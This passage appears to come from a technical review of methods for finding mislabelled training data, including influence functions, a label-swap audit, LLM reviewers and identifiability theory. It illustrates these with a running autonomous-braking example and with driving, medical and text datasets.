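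Unusual examples can also score high just because their gradients are large, a problem that *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes for TracIn. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the original MNIST digits by self-influence in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) and judged 16 of the top 20 to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous. That is a good yield for a reviewer, but they did not count the two groups separately, and an ambiguous digit, such as a badly written 3 that looks like an 8, may still be correctly labelled.

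Duplicates cause the opposite problem. Pruthi and colleagues observe that deleting one of several copies may change nothing, even though the copies have a large effect together. Deleting one "do not brake" record from the 1,000 moves $\theta$ only from 0.7 to 0.7007. One remedy is to use Shapley values, which average an example's effect over many subsets of the data. Researchers have adapted an in-context version to preference labels.

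### Approximations that fail in deep networks

The derivation assumed that training had reached a unique minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that large networks have many optima and that training usually stops before reaching any of them, which can leave the Hessian without a usable inverse. Engineers therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small positive number called damping to its diagonal.

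*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for deep, wide ones such as ResNet-50. However, *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) describes the matter as unsettled because researchers lack a robust way to check the estimates in the hardest cases.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that influence functions for neural networks match leave-one-out retraining poorly but closely match the *proximal Bregman response function*. This is the effect of reweighting an example while penalising any move away from the trained model's parameters and outputs. The paper argues that this quantity can still identify mislabelled examples. That seems right for ranking suspect labels, but an engineer who wants to know whether deleting a label will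 make the next model safer needs the retraining result, which influence functions estimate poorly.

### Scores that change between training runs

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) trained pairs of models that differed only in their random starting point, the order of the data or the number of examples per training step. The influence scores were very sensitive to all three, and to small changes in damping.

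*Make Every Example Count* (2023) found self-influence more stable. With one estimator applied to the first layer, two runs of a question-answering model shared 78% of the top tenth of their rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.78. For a translation model, the correlation was similar, at 0.73, but the two runs shared only 41% of the top tenth. The paper concludes that self-influence is robust enough for finding outliers. That conclusion is generous for the translation model, since a reviewer who checked the top tenth after a second run would find mostly different examples.

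Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, treat the variation as part of the definition. They ask how easily a statistical test could distinguish training runs that include an example from runs that leave it out. Such a test can wrongly conclude that the example was left out (with probability $\alpha$) or fail to notice that it was (with probability $\beta$). If the results of both kinds of run follow bell curves of equal width, one number describes how far apart the curves are:

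$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that misses half of the omissions corresponds to $\mu \approx 1.6$. If an example has no effect beyond the usual variation between runs, $\mu$ is zero.

Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so f-INE estimates it from one training run. After each epoch, it draws one batch with the suspect example and one without it, and measures how well each batch's gradient lines up with the gradient of the test example. The two sets of measurements only approximate training runs with and without the suspect example, because the model trains on it throughout.

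Panda and colleagues also tested f-INE on a Llama-3.1-8B model they had fine-tuned on data containing 50 instructions biased against a named politician. The 20% of the data that f-INE scored as most influential contained over 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. The f-INE scores also varied 64% less between runs than the LESS scores. But when they mislabelled 20% of the MNIST digits, f-INE was only 0.05% better than TracIn at finding the errors. Stable scores make a review reproducible, but on this evidence they do little to make it more accurate.

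### Flipped labels in digits and chest X-rays

In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) studied labeling mistakes concentrated in one class, as might happen when annotators consistently overlook a condition in some patients. They measured each training example's average influence on the losses of test cases that the model got wrong, instead of its self-influence.

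Their first data set held about 11,800 images of the digits 4 and 9. They relabelled a fifth of the 9s as 4s, trained a small network, and approximated the Hessian by its diagonal. At one cutoff, the scores flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels (over 1,000) and only 0.4% of the others (about 40). For one misclassified 9, the ten most harmful training images all had flipped labels.

The second data set was CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels to negative, then trained a ResNet18 network to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Flipped labels again tended to have higher scores, but many unflipped labels also had high scores. In the example they show, only three of the ten images scored as most harmful had flipped labels.

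The researchers consider three flipped labels out of ten meaningful because that exceeds the 20% flip rate. This is weak evidence, since ten random draws from a set with 20% flipped labels would include three or more about a third of the time. Some of the other seven labels may also be wrong, because nobody rechecked the originals. The researchers suggest that the network may not have fully learned the complex images, and that computing the Hessian from only its last layer made the scores less reliable. Some of the harmful scans also had odd patterns or artefacts, which could make a correctly labelled image influential.

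Averaging over misclassified test cases has a further weakness when labels are inseparable. Suppose the braking test set has the same 700-to-300 split as the training set. A model that always brakes is then wrong only on test records labelled "do not brake". With $\theta = 0.7$, each "brake" training label has an influence of $+0.21$ on those records, so the method would mark all 700 as harmful.

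### How memorisation hides a wrong label

A large network can fit nearly every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, provided the inputs differ. Once it does, influence functions can no longer show which labels do harm. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) shows that when a model trained with squared error fits an example exactly, the influence formula gives that example no influence on any prediction, because it multiplies by the gradient of the example's loss, which is zero.

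Classifiers that output probabilities behave in much the same way. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, which proposes the label-swap audit, writes the gradient for recorded label $y$ as

$$\nabla L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla\varphi$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the label. $\varphi$ is the network's score for the label minus a weighted average of its scores for the other classes. As $p_y$ rises from 0.5 to 0.999, the factor $1-p_y$ shrinks 500-fold. Self-influence contains the gradient twice, so it shrinks 250,000-fold if nothing else changes. The loss falls as well, and a memorised wrong label ends up looking like a correct one.

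But the factor $1-p_y$ multiplies every entry of the gradient equally, so it changes the gradient's size without changing the proportions between entries. Gradients of $(0.3, -0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.0003, -0.0001, 0.0001)$ both become $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ after the audit takes absolute values and divides by their sum. The paper calls this normalised list the *gradient allocation*.

### The label-swap audit

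The audit needs only the trained model and its labelled training examples. It works in five steps:

1. Compute each example's gradient allocation under its recorded label, using parameters from the last four blocks of the network.
2. Average the allocations of all examples with the same recorded label to get one typical pattern per class.
3. Find the other class whose typical pattern is most similar to the example's own.
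4. Recompute the example's allocation as if that class were its label.
5. For each of the two labels, take the similarity to that label's class pattern and subtract the highest similarity to any other class. Flag the example if the new label has the higher result.

A photograph of a cat labelled "dog" activates the network as other cat photographs do, but its error signal is that of the "dog" label, so its allocation doesn't closely resemble that of either class. Changing the label to "cat" makes both the activations and the error signal match the cat class.

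The main test used CIFAR-10N, which pairs CIFAR-10 photographs with new human labels. In its noisiest version, 40.2% of the labels are wrong. After 40 epochs, two networks had fitted 99–100% of the wrong labels. Step 5's result for the recorded label alone still separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.94–0.96, while loss, gradient size and self-influence reached only 0.73–0.76. For one of the networks, ViT-S, the full comparison looks like this:

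| Score | What it needs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | Final model | 0.747 |
| Loss | Final model | 0.757 |
| Label-swap audit | Final model | 0.965 |
| TracIn | Five checkpoints | 0.934 |
| Confident learning | Four further models | 0.967 |
| Loss after two epochs | One early checkpoint | 0.980 |

The method in the last row gives a good result with the least work. An engineer who controls the training should save a checkpoint before the network memorises anything and read the loss from it. The audit is more useful to someone who receives a finished model and its data, such as a hospital or a regulator.

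Across 11 sets of noisy image labels, the audit and confident learning separated wrong from right labels about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.958 and 0.969. The audit's flags were correct more often (94% compared with 85%), but confident learning came closer to the true number of errors. When the researchers moved 40% of the labels in some CIFAR-10 classes to a similar class, the audit was clearly better, with an AUC of 0.992 compared with 0.919. Retraining without the flagged images gave almost the same average accuracy for both methods, about 90%.

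The audit did much worse on text, with an average AUC of 0.723. Its estimates of the error rate could also vary widely between runs. On one set of question pairs with 38.8% wrong labels, five runs of the same model gave estimates from 2.3% to 46.7%. The paper describes the estimate as a lower bound once a model has fitted its wrong labels, but two of the five estimates exceeded the true rate.

The audit would not resolve the braking conflict either. With only two classes, swapping a record's label reverses the signs of its gradient. The audit ignores those signs, so all 1,000 identical records have the same allocation. If the training set also contains clear-cut records of both kinds, that allocation will be closer to one class pattern than the other. The audit would then flag every record with the opposite label, probably the 300 marked "do not brake", whether or not those labels are wrong.

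### Few errors found where annotators disagree

The audit misses most of the wrong labels on difficult images. In a test on CIFAR-10H, each image received the label chosen by one random annotator, which made 5.2% of the labels wrong. Of those wrong labels, 62% were on images where fewer than 90% of annotators had chosen the true class, compared with 10% of the correct labels.

On these disputed images, the audit found 11–18% of the wrong labels, compared with 39% on the rest. A sample of 5,000 images would have about 260 wrong labels, about 160 of them on disputed images. The audit would find 18 to 29 of those 160. Confident learning had a higher AUC on this data set (0.981 versus 0.900).

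Similar classes cause the same difficulty in CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with human labels. The audit found 54% of the wrong labels that named an unrelated class but only 28% of those that named a related one, such as another kind of tree.

Some of the CIFAR-10H errors may have been impossible for anyone to see, because a label counts as wrong here if it differs from the original CIFAR-10 label, and annotators saw only the shrunken pictures. That does little to help someone deciding whether to accept a batch of labels. The audit flagged 1.4% of the CIFAR-10H labels when 5.2% were wrong, and most of the errors it missed were on images that people also found hard.

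## How many label errors do safety-critical datasets hold, and how many do detectors find?

Most of the tests described so far used labels that researchers had flipped themselves, so they knew where every added error was. To find real errors, people have to recheck labels. If they recheck only the labels that a detector flags, they can measure its *precision*, the share of flagged labels that are actually wrong. To measure its *recall*, the share of all wrong labels that it finds, they also have to check labels it did not flag. Few audits of safety-critical data do this, so many published error counts are minimums.

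### Missing road users in driving data

KITTI is a collection of street photographs in which annotators drew a box around each road user. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had several annotators search 1,497 of these images again and mark every person they could find. Groups of at least 11 people then answered short questions about each box, such as whether it showed a real human and what that person was doing. The researchers calculated the probability that a box showed a pedestrian by multiplying the share who saw a real human by the share who saw someone standing or walking. A check of 200 images suggested that this procedure missed about 0.5% of pedestrians.

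The number of errors depends on which pedestrians count. Under strict settings, a pedestrian counts only if it has a probability of at least 0.8, has a box at least 25 pixels tall, and is outside the areas that KITTI marks as containing unlabelled objects. By this standard, the original labels missed 97 pedestrians and had badly fitting boxes for another 109. The paper divides these 206 errors by the sum of the errors and the 896 original boxes, which gives a rate of 18%. Under the loosest settings, there are 862 errors and the rate is 49%.

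The paper gives 18% as a minimum, but the same formula gives about 13% if we count only the 129 errors involving pedestrians at least 40 pixels tall. The formula also counts a badly fitting box the same as a missing one. For a braking system, the 97 pedestrians without any box are more worrying, because the network learns from those images to treat the pedestrians as background.

Penquitt and colleagues then tested whether neural networks could find the errors. If a network draws a box around a person where KITTI has none, a reviewer can check whether the label is missing. In the main comparison of 330 errors, reviewers who checked every suggestion would have found 186 using YOLOX (missing 44%) and 260 using Cascade R-CNN (missing 21%). On looser settings, such as no minimum height, the networks missed up to 66% of the errors.

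Label-error detectors that rank a network's predictions can't find a pedestrian the network missed. Pedestrians missed by both the annotator and the network are probably small, badly lit or partly hidden, and these are the ones a driving system most needs in its training data.

*Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that looks for objects that commercial labelling companies missed in laser scans. An engineer specifies features such as size and speed, and the system learns from existing labels which values are usual. It then picks out unlabelled objects that a trained model detected consistently from one scan to the next, and ranks the most plausible first. In public data from the ride-hailing company Lyft, it found an unlabelled truck within 25 metres of the recording car.

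On the Lyft data and an in-house collection, recall reached 75%, and precision was up to twice that of hand-written rules. These figures don't give an error rate for either data set. Ranking plausible objects first might also put an overturned lorry near the bottom of the reviewer's list because of its unusual shape.

Cityscapes is a set of street scenes in which annotators assigned a class to each region of the image. In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues published 459 label errors from the Cityscapes validation images. They found 228 by reviewing an older detector's suggestions and another 231 by reviewing their own detector's suggestions. They describe the 459 as a selection, so the number can't be used to calculate an error rate.

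### Consultants who rate the same patients differently

Many medical labels are judgements, and there may be no correct answer to check them against. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues studied 11 intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant rated the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability), using six values such as heart rate, blood pressure and drug doses. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another dataset.

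They measured agreement between models with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching ratings and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two models agree on 60% of patients and chance alone would produce 46% agreement, their kappa is about 0.26. Kappa averaged 0.255 across all pairs of models and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48.

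Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of this. A model could reproduce the ratings of two of the consultants fairly well, which suggests that each followed a consistent rule. One used C for two patients and E for six, while the other used C for 22 and E for one. The kappa between their models was only 0.27. All the consultants saw the same six values, so a missing feature can't by itself explain why they disagreed, although they may have imagined different circumstances behind the numbers.

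When annotators disagree, a common remedy is to train on their majority vote. Sylolypavan and colleagues scored models by whether they gave an A to patients who left intensive care alive within the hour and an E to those who died. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254. One trained on the majority vote of only the consultants whose ratings were easiest to learn scored 0.438, and the paper recommends this selective vote. But half the patients left alive, so a model that always answered A would score 0.5, more than either model. The selective vote may be better than the full vote, but these scores are weak evidence that it produces good labels.

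The study doesn't show what share of the ratings was wrong. Sixty records is a small training set for five categories. No consultant rated the same record twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual consultants rating inconsistently.

### Language models as reviewers

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used the language models GPT-4 and PaLM 2 to check the labels of 160 examples from each of four text data sets. Each label records whether a text is factually consistent with a source, such as a summary with the article it summarises. The researchers averaged the models' probabilities over four differently worded instructions. Where the result contradicted the label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing the label or the models' answer.

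| Data set | Type of text | Models contradicted the label | Label was wrong | Share of contradictions that exposed an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Claims checked against Wikipedia | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

When the models predicted a different label with more than 95% confidence, the original label was wrong over two thirds of the time. Confidence is therefore useful for deciding which labels to review first.

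The rates of 6% to 21% leave out any error that the models shared with the annotators, because nobody rechecked examples on which the models and annotators agreed. The rates may also include some defensible labels, since the two researchers initially agreed on only 76% of the examples they judged. Language models have improved greatly since this test, and newer ones would probably raise fewer false alarms, but they would still miss any error they shared with the annotators.

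Other text collections seem to have fewer errors. *Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) reports that earlier work found around 2% of labels wrong in several widely used data sets, and sometimes more than 5%.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

When only 2% of labels are wrong, even a good detector's flags are unreliable. Suppose a data set has 100,000 labels, of which 2,000 are wrong. A detector with 80% recall flags 1,600 of the wrong labels. If it also flags 5% of the 98,000 correct labels, that adds 4,900 false alarms. Only about 25% of its 6,500 flags are then right.

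In general, if $\pi$ is the share of labels that are wrong, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of correct labels flagged by mistake, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The same detector looks very different on data with other error rates:

| Labels that are wrong | Errors found | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 400 | 4,975 | 7% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
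| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 40% | 32,000 | 3,000 | 91% |

Many published tests flip 20% or 40% of the labels. A detector with about 91% precision in such a test should raise three false alarms for every real error it finds in data with 2% errors. For half its flags to be right at that error rate, it could flag at most 1.6% of the correct labels.

AUC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. A detector that only sorts labels into flagged and unflagged, with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, has an AUC of 0.875 at every error rate in the table. For this reason, Klie and colleagues advise against using AUC for label errors and prefer *average precision*, which averages the precision at each rank where an error appears.

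### Random flips and human mistakes

Human labelling mistakes are harder to find than random label changes. Klie and colleagues tested 18 detectors on nine English text data sets. The best average precision was 0.98 on a set of travel requests with randomly changed labels, but 0.19 on CoNLL-2003, a set of news articles in which annotators labelled names as people, places, organisations or other. The CoNLL-2003 errors were real ones that people had later corrected. Random changes weren't always easy to find, though, and the best score for detecting them in one set of film reviews was 0.50.

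Randomly flipping a label usually gives an ordinary example an unlikely label that many similar examples contradict. Annotators, however, tend to repeat their mistakes. In CoNLL-2003, they labelled the football club Fiorentina as an organisation but the Japanese national team as a place. If most national teams have the wrong label, a model learns the wrong rule and flags the few correct labels.

Of the 293 errors in CoNLL-2003, 165 were each found by at most three of the 16 methods that Klie and colleagues could apply. About three quarters of those 165 were inconsistencies like the one over football teams. Some methods that only count how often each name receives each label did better on the moderately difficult inconsistencies, though they missed many easier errors.

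In the Cityscapes study, Penquitt and colleagues trained a detector on errors they made by deleting labels, changing their class and inserting labels for objects that didn't exist. They then tested it on errors made the same way and on the 459 real errors.

| | Simulated errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors to find | 3,106 | 459 |
| Errors found | 2,975 (96%) | 323 (70%) |
| False alarms | 4,423 | 4,568 |
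| Flags that are right | 40% | 7% |

The fall in recall shows that the real errors were harder to detect. Precision fell mostly because there were only about a seventh as many errors to find, while the number of false alarms hardly changed. Even if the detector had still found 96% of the errors, only 9% of its flags would have been right.

Recall is probably below even 70%, because the 459 errors include only those that one of two detectors had already suggested. The detector also did slightly better without the photograph, using only the labels and another network's predictions. That suggests it mainly learned to assess disagreements between those labels and predictions, in which case it will miss objects that the other network also misses.

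### What the AQuA benchmark measures

*AQuA*, by Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, compared four detectors on images, text, tables and sensor recordings: AUM, confident learning, CINCER and SimiFeat. CINCER is related to AUM and can ask an expert to relabel examples. SimiFeat compares each example's label with those of its nearest neighbours. The researchers altered 2%, 10% or 40% of the labels. SimiFeat ranked first overall, closely followed by CINCER, and confident learning ranked last. Errors that depended on the individual example were harder to find than uniformly random ones.

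The benchmark's scoring method makes the ranking less informative than it looks. It calculates one F1 for correct labels and another for wrong ones, then averages them, weighted by the number of labels in each group, so correct labels dominate the score when errors are rare. When 2% of labels are wrong, a detector that flags nothing has an F1 of 0.99 on correct labels and zero on wrong ones, which gives it a weighted score of 0.97. It scores 0.85 when 10% are wrong and 0.45 when 40% are wrong, for an average of about 0.758 over the three error rates.

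When label errors were uniformly random, AUM's average score was between 0.733 and 0.760 on every data set, which is the range to expect from a detector that flags almost nothing. On a set of chest X-rays, none of the four detectors reached 0.758.

The benchmark also includes social media posts labelled for hate speech. Wrong labels can teach a moderation system to accept abuse or remove harmless posts. Goswami and colleagues show that the original labels contain errors but don't estimate how many. With uniformly random errors added, SimiFeat scored best on these posts, at 0.777. That is barely better than flagging nothing, so there is little reason to trust any of the four detectors with such data.

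Confident learning often scored far below 0.758 (0.456 on CIFAR-10), so it must have raised many false alarms. It did much better in the earlier comparison with the label-swap audit. Weak classifiers may explain part of the difference, because confident learning depends on accurate predictions and AQuA's classifiers scored only 0.743 on CIFAR-10 even without added errors.

### Removing flagged examples

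Removing all 6,500 flagged examples from the set of 100,000 would cut the error rate from 2% to 0.4%, leaving 400 wrong labels among 93,500. It would also remove 4,900 correct labels. This would do more harm than removing 4,900 correct labels at random, because detectors are most likely to flag labels that are rare among similar examples. A class with only 1,000 examples could lose all of them. The bushfire filter came close to this when it removed about 95% of the fire days.

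Removing suspected label errors often does little for accuracy. Goswami and colleagues found no significant overall difference between models trained on uncleaned data and those trained on data cleaned with AUM, CINCER or SimiFeat. But the effects on individual data sets were sometimes large. On the chest X-rays without added errors, the final model's F1 was 0.560 with no cleaning, 0.570 after SimiFeat and 0.252 after confident learning. On the hate-speech posts, CINCER raised F1 from 0.736 to 0.771. Even these gains are uncertain, because the test labels can contain the same kinds of error as the training labels.

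### Relabelling flagged examples

Relabelling keeps the rare examples in the data, but it can add errors. In a two-class data set with 2,000 wrong labels, switching every flagged label would correct 1,600 errors and create 4,900, raising the total to 5,300. Automatic switching reduces errors only when more than half the flags are right.

Nahum and colleagues found that switching flagged labels worked better than removing the examples when their language models were highly confident. Over two thirds of these high-confidence flags were correct in their expert check, and switching kept the training set at its full size. The final model's performance improved by up to 4%.

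Human review improves the labels only if the reviewer's error rate is lower than the detector's precision. If a reviewer gives the wrong answer with probability $e$ on any flagged example, the review corrects $1{,}600(1-e)$ errors and creates $4{,}900e$ new ones. The two are equal when $e = 1{,}600/6{,}500$, or about 25%, which is the detector's precision in this case. At a precision of 7%, as in the test on real Cityscapes errors, even a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would leave the data worse than before.

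Penquitt and colleagues conclude from their work on KITTI pedestrians that low-quality relabelling adds more errors than it removes. Their quickest procedure asked 11 people whether a box showed a pedestrian. It took about 38 seconds of work per box and created several hundred errors. Their most careful procedure collected an average of 48 answers per box and took about 125 seconds. Reviewing 6,500 flags would take about 68 hours with the first procedure and 225 with the second.

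In the intensive care study, relabelling could also erase something useful. Sylolypavan and colleagues warn that cleaning may remove valid differences between consultants' judgements.

### Giving flagged examples less weight

An engineer can also keep a flagged example but reduce its effect on training. This looks like a safe compromise, but it can still reverse a decision about a rare danger. In the earlier example with 20 "brake" labels among 1,000 records, braking is the better choice as long as the probability of "brake" is above 1/101. Giving each of the 20 records a weight of $w$ changes that probability to

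$$\frac{20w}{980 + 20w}$$

This falls below 1/101 when $w$ is less than 0.49. Halving the weight of the 20 records just preserves the decision to brake, but a slightly larger cut reverses it. If the labels are correct, the car then fails to stop when it should.

### Leaving the labels alone

There is a serious argument for ignoring the errors. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved that among methods that use only the recorded labels, training as if every label were correct is close to the best possible in the worst case. They also trained a simple classifier this way, on features from a network that had learned without labels, and got the best results to date on CIFAR images with human labelling errors.

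Their proof relies on a measure called *relative signal strength*. With two classes, let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability of one class for input $x$ and $\tilde\eta(x)$ its probability in the recorded labels. The signal strength is

$$\max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta(x) - \tfrac12}{\eta(x) - \tfrac12},\; 0\right\}$$

If "brake" is right 90% of the time and annotators record it 70% of the time, the strength is $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$. The right answer is still the more common label, and more data will help a classifier learn it. If "brake" is right 40% of the time and annotators record it 70% of the time, the strength is zero. Labelling errors have made the wrong answer the more common label, and collecting more data labelled the same way won't reveal this.

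The theorem treats all mistakes as equally serious, which limits its use for safety. Suppose "brake" is right for 5% of records, but annotators miss nine in ten of those cases, so only 0.5% are labeled "brake". "Do not brake" is the more common answer either way, so the signal strength is high, at 1.1. But braking is justified when the share is above 1/101, or about 1%, and the true share is above that threshold while the recorded share is below it. A model trained on the recorded labels would make the wrong decision even though the theorem predicts no difficulty.

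### Mistakes that average accuracy hides

In *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how wrong labels affect individual patients. They used five clinical data sets, treated the original labels as correct, and changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative. They trained some models without correcting for the errors and others with a training loss adjusted for a known error rate.

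On data for predicting death in hospital, the correction worked well on average. With 40% of the positive labels changed, it reduced the true error rate from 33.2% to 19.4%, almost the same rate as with only 5% changed. But 19.5% of the cases still had what the paper calls *regret*, meaning that checking the model's prediction against the recorded label gives the wrong answer about whether it was correct.

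The paper proves that regret is unavoidable, which with two classes follows almost directly from the definition. When a label is wrong, the prediction must match either the recorded label or the true one, but it can't match both, so regret equals the share of wrong labels whatever the model predicts. Only correcting labels or making fewer predictions can lower it, so a different training method would not help.

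Nagaraj and colleagues also report that changing 5% of positive labels leaves over half the patients exposed to this uncertainty. About half the patients were positive, so the change made roughly 2.5% of all labels wrong and left about 52.5% of patients with a negative label. Any of those negative labels could be wrong, but the chance for each is only $2.5/52.5$, or about 5%.

The most worrying cases are those where the model is wrong but the label makes it look right, such as when a patient with cancer is labeled healthy and the model predicts the same. In the lung cancer data with 40% of positive labels changed, this happened to 23.4% of patients without the correction for label errors and 11.3% with it. The correction cut these hidden mistakes by about half, even though it couldn't change regret.

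Nagaraj and colleagues look for the patients most at risk of a wrong prediction. They use the known error rate to generate many plausible versions of the true labels, train a model on each, and measure how often each patient's prediction differs from the plausible label. In one test with 20% of positive labels changed, they withheld predictions for the 40% of patients with the least certain results. The error rate on the remaining patients was 6.6% lower than when they used the model's ordinary probabilities to choose which patients to leave out. A hospital could send the withheld cases to a clinician, but it would first need a good estimate of how often its labels are wrong, and for which patients.

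## Can the data alone show whether a label is wrong or the input is insufficient?

None of the detectors could determine whether the 300 "do not brake" labels were mistakes. A better detector would not help, because two different histories produce the same table. In the *wet-road explanation*, 700 of the records come from wet roads and 300 from dry ones, annotators saw the road on video, and every label is right. In the *error explanation*, "brake" is right for all 1,000 records, and annotators got 30% of them wrong. Any method that receives only the table must give the same output for both, even though the fix is a road-surface sensor in the first case and 300 corrected labels in the second.

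Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if, given unlimited data, only one value of it fits. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, give an example with three classes, where the recorded labels split 25%, 45% and 30%. The true shares could be 18%, 59% and 23% under one set of annotator error rates, or 13%, 70% and 17% under another. Both reproduce the recorded split exactly, so collecting more records of the same kind can't show which is correct. An engineer has to add either an assumption about how annotators err or more labels for the same records.

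### Anchor points

Most of the theory assumes, as confident learning does, that error rates depend only on the true class. Under this assumption, annotators record a true "brake" as "do not brake" with probability $\alpha$, and make the opposite mistake with probability $\beta$, at every distance and speed. Clear-cut records can therefore be used to estimate the error rates for disputed ones.

An *anchor point* is an input whose true class is certain, or nearly so. If a car is doing 80 km/h five metres behind a stationary lorry, "brake" is certainly right, so the share of "do not brake" labels there is $\alpha$. An empty road gives $\beta$ in the same way. If $\eta$ is the true share of "brake" among the disputed records, then

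$$0.7 = (1-\alpha)\eta + \beta(1-\eta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \eta = \frac{0.7-\beta}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, $\eta$ is about 0.76 and only about 88 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. Under the error explanation, $\alpha$ would be 0.3, and annotators would also mislabel 30% of the stationary-lorry records. An engineer who found almost no errors in those records could reject the error explanation, but only if annotators make mistakes as often on obvious records as on hard ones.

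The method also needs real anchor points. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) explains that engineers often don't know where these are and use the inputs with the highest predicted probabilities instead. This substitution is misleading when the classes overlap. If even the clearest "brake" records call for braking only 90% of the time, 10% of the correct labels there will be "do not brake", and the method will count them as a 10% error rate. Small mistakes in the error rates can also matter. In the paper's five-class example, changing two of the rates, by about 2% of the total, changed the most probable class.

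### Mutual irreducibility

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) uses a weaker condition, *mutual irreducibility*. It holds if neither class's input distribution is a mixture that includes some share of the other's. For continuous measurements, this means that the ratio of the two classes' densities gets arbitrarily close to zero in some places and grows without limit in others.

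Classes can overlap and still meet this condition. Two bell curves of equal width and different means overlap everywhere, but the ratio of each class to the other grows without limit farther out on its own side. The condition fails if one curve is wider. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 and means one unit apart, up to 42% of the wider class could be made up of the narrower one. That maximum falls to 11% when the means are three units apart.

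Two groups of 1,000 records show what the assumption does:

| Group | Labelled "brake" | Labelled "do not brake" | True share of "brake" if every label is right | True share of "brake" under mutual irreducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 700 | 300 | 70% | 100% |
| Far | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0% |

Both sets of true shares fit the recorded labels, as do many in between. In the last column, $\alpha$ is 0.3, $\beta$ is 0.1 and 400 of the 2,000 labels are wrong. Blanchard and colleagues prove that only the solution with the most label noise is mutually irreducible. Assuming mutual irreducibility therefore attributes as much of the disagreement as possible to annotator error, which is wrong if an unrecorded wet road caused the split.

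They also prove that any general rule must choose this solution if the rule always gives an answer, treats the classes alike and meets two stability conditions. That makes the solution a sensible mathematical default, but it isn't evidence about what annotators did.

The assumption is more reasonable in the problem that motivated their work, telling neutrons from gamma rays by the pulses they produce in a detector. Neutron sources also emit gamma rays, so up to about half the pulses recorded as neutrons may be something else. These wrong labels come from the mixture of particles reaching the detector, not from a person misjudging an ambiguous pulse.

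### Unknown error rates

Without anchor points or mutual irreducibility, the data usually don't determine even the best classifier. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates*, still assume that error rates depend only on the class, and treat the true frequency of each class as fixed. They prove that the recorded data determine the best classifier only when there are two equally common classes.

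With two classes, the most accurate classifier brakes when $\eta$ is above one half. In terms of the recorded labels, this means that the share of "brake" is above

$$\frac{1-\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

Without label errors, the cutoff is 50%. If annotators miss 30% of the true "brake" cases and make no other mistakes, the cutoff falls to 35%. The right decision for a group with 40% "brake" labels then changes from "do not brake" to "brake". When the true classes are equally common, the cutoff equals the share of "brake" labels in the whole training set, so an engineer can calculate it from the labels without knowing $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

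This exception rarely helps in safety work, because dangerous cases are usually rare. Bakshi and Maity note that the recorded labels are not enough to confirm that the true classes are balanced. The exception also applies only when both kinds of mistake are equally serious. With the earlier 1/101 threshold for braking, the matching cutoff for recorded labels again depends on the unknown error rates.

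*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues, 2021) presents a test of whether $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ. Experts supply inputs for which the two classes are equally likely to be the true label. If the error rates are equal, half of the recorded labels for these inputs should be "brake", whereas $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$ would give 40%. The test can reveal errors that favour one class, but it can't show how many labels are wrong, because an even split is expected whether annotators mislabel none of the records or a fifth of them.

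### Errors concentrated on hard cases

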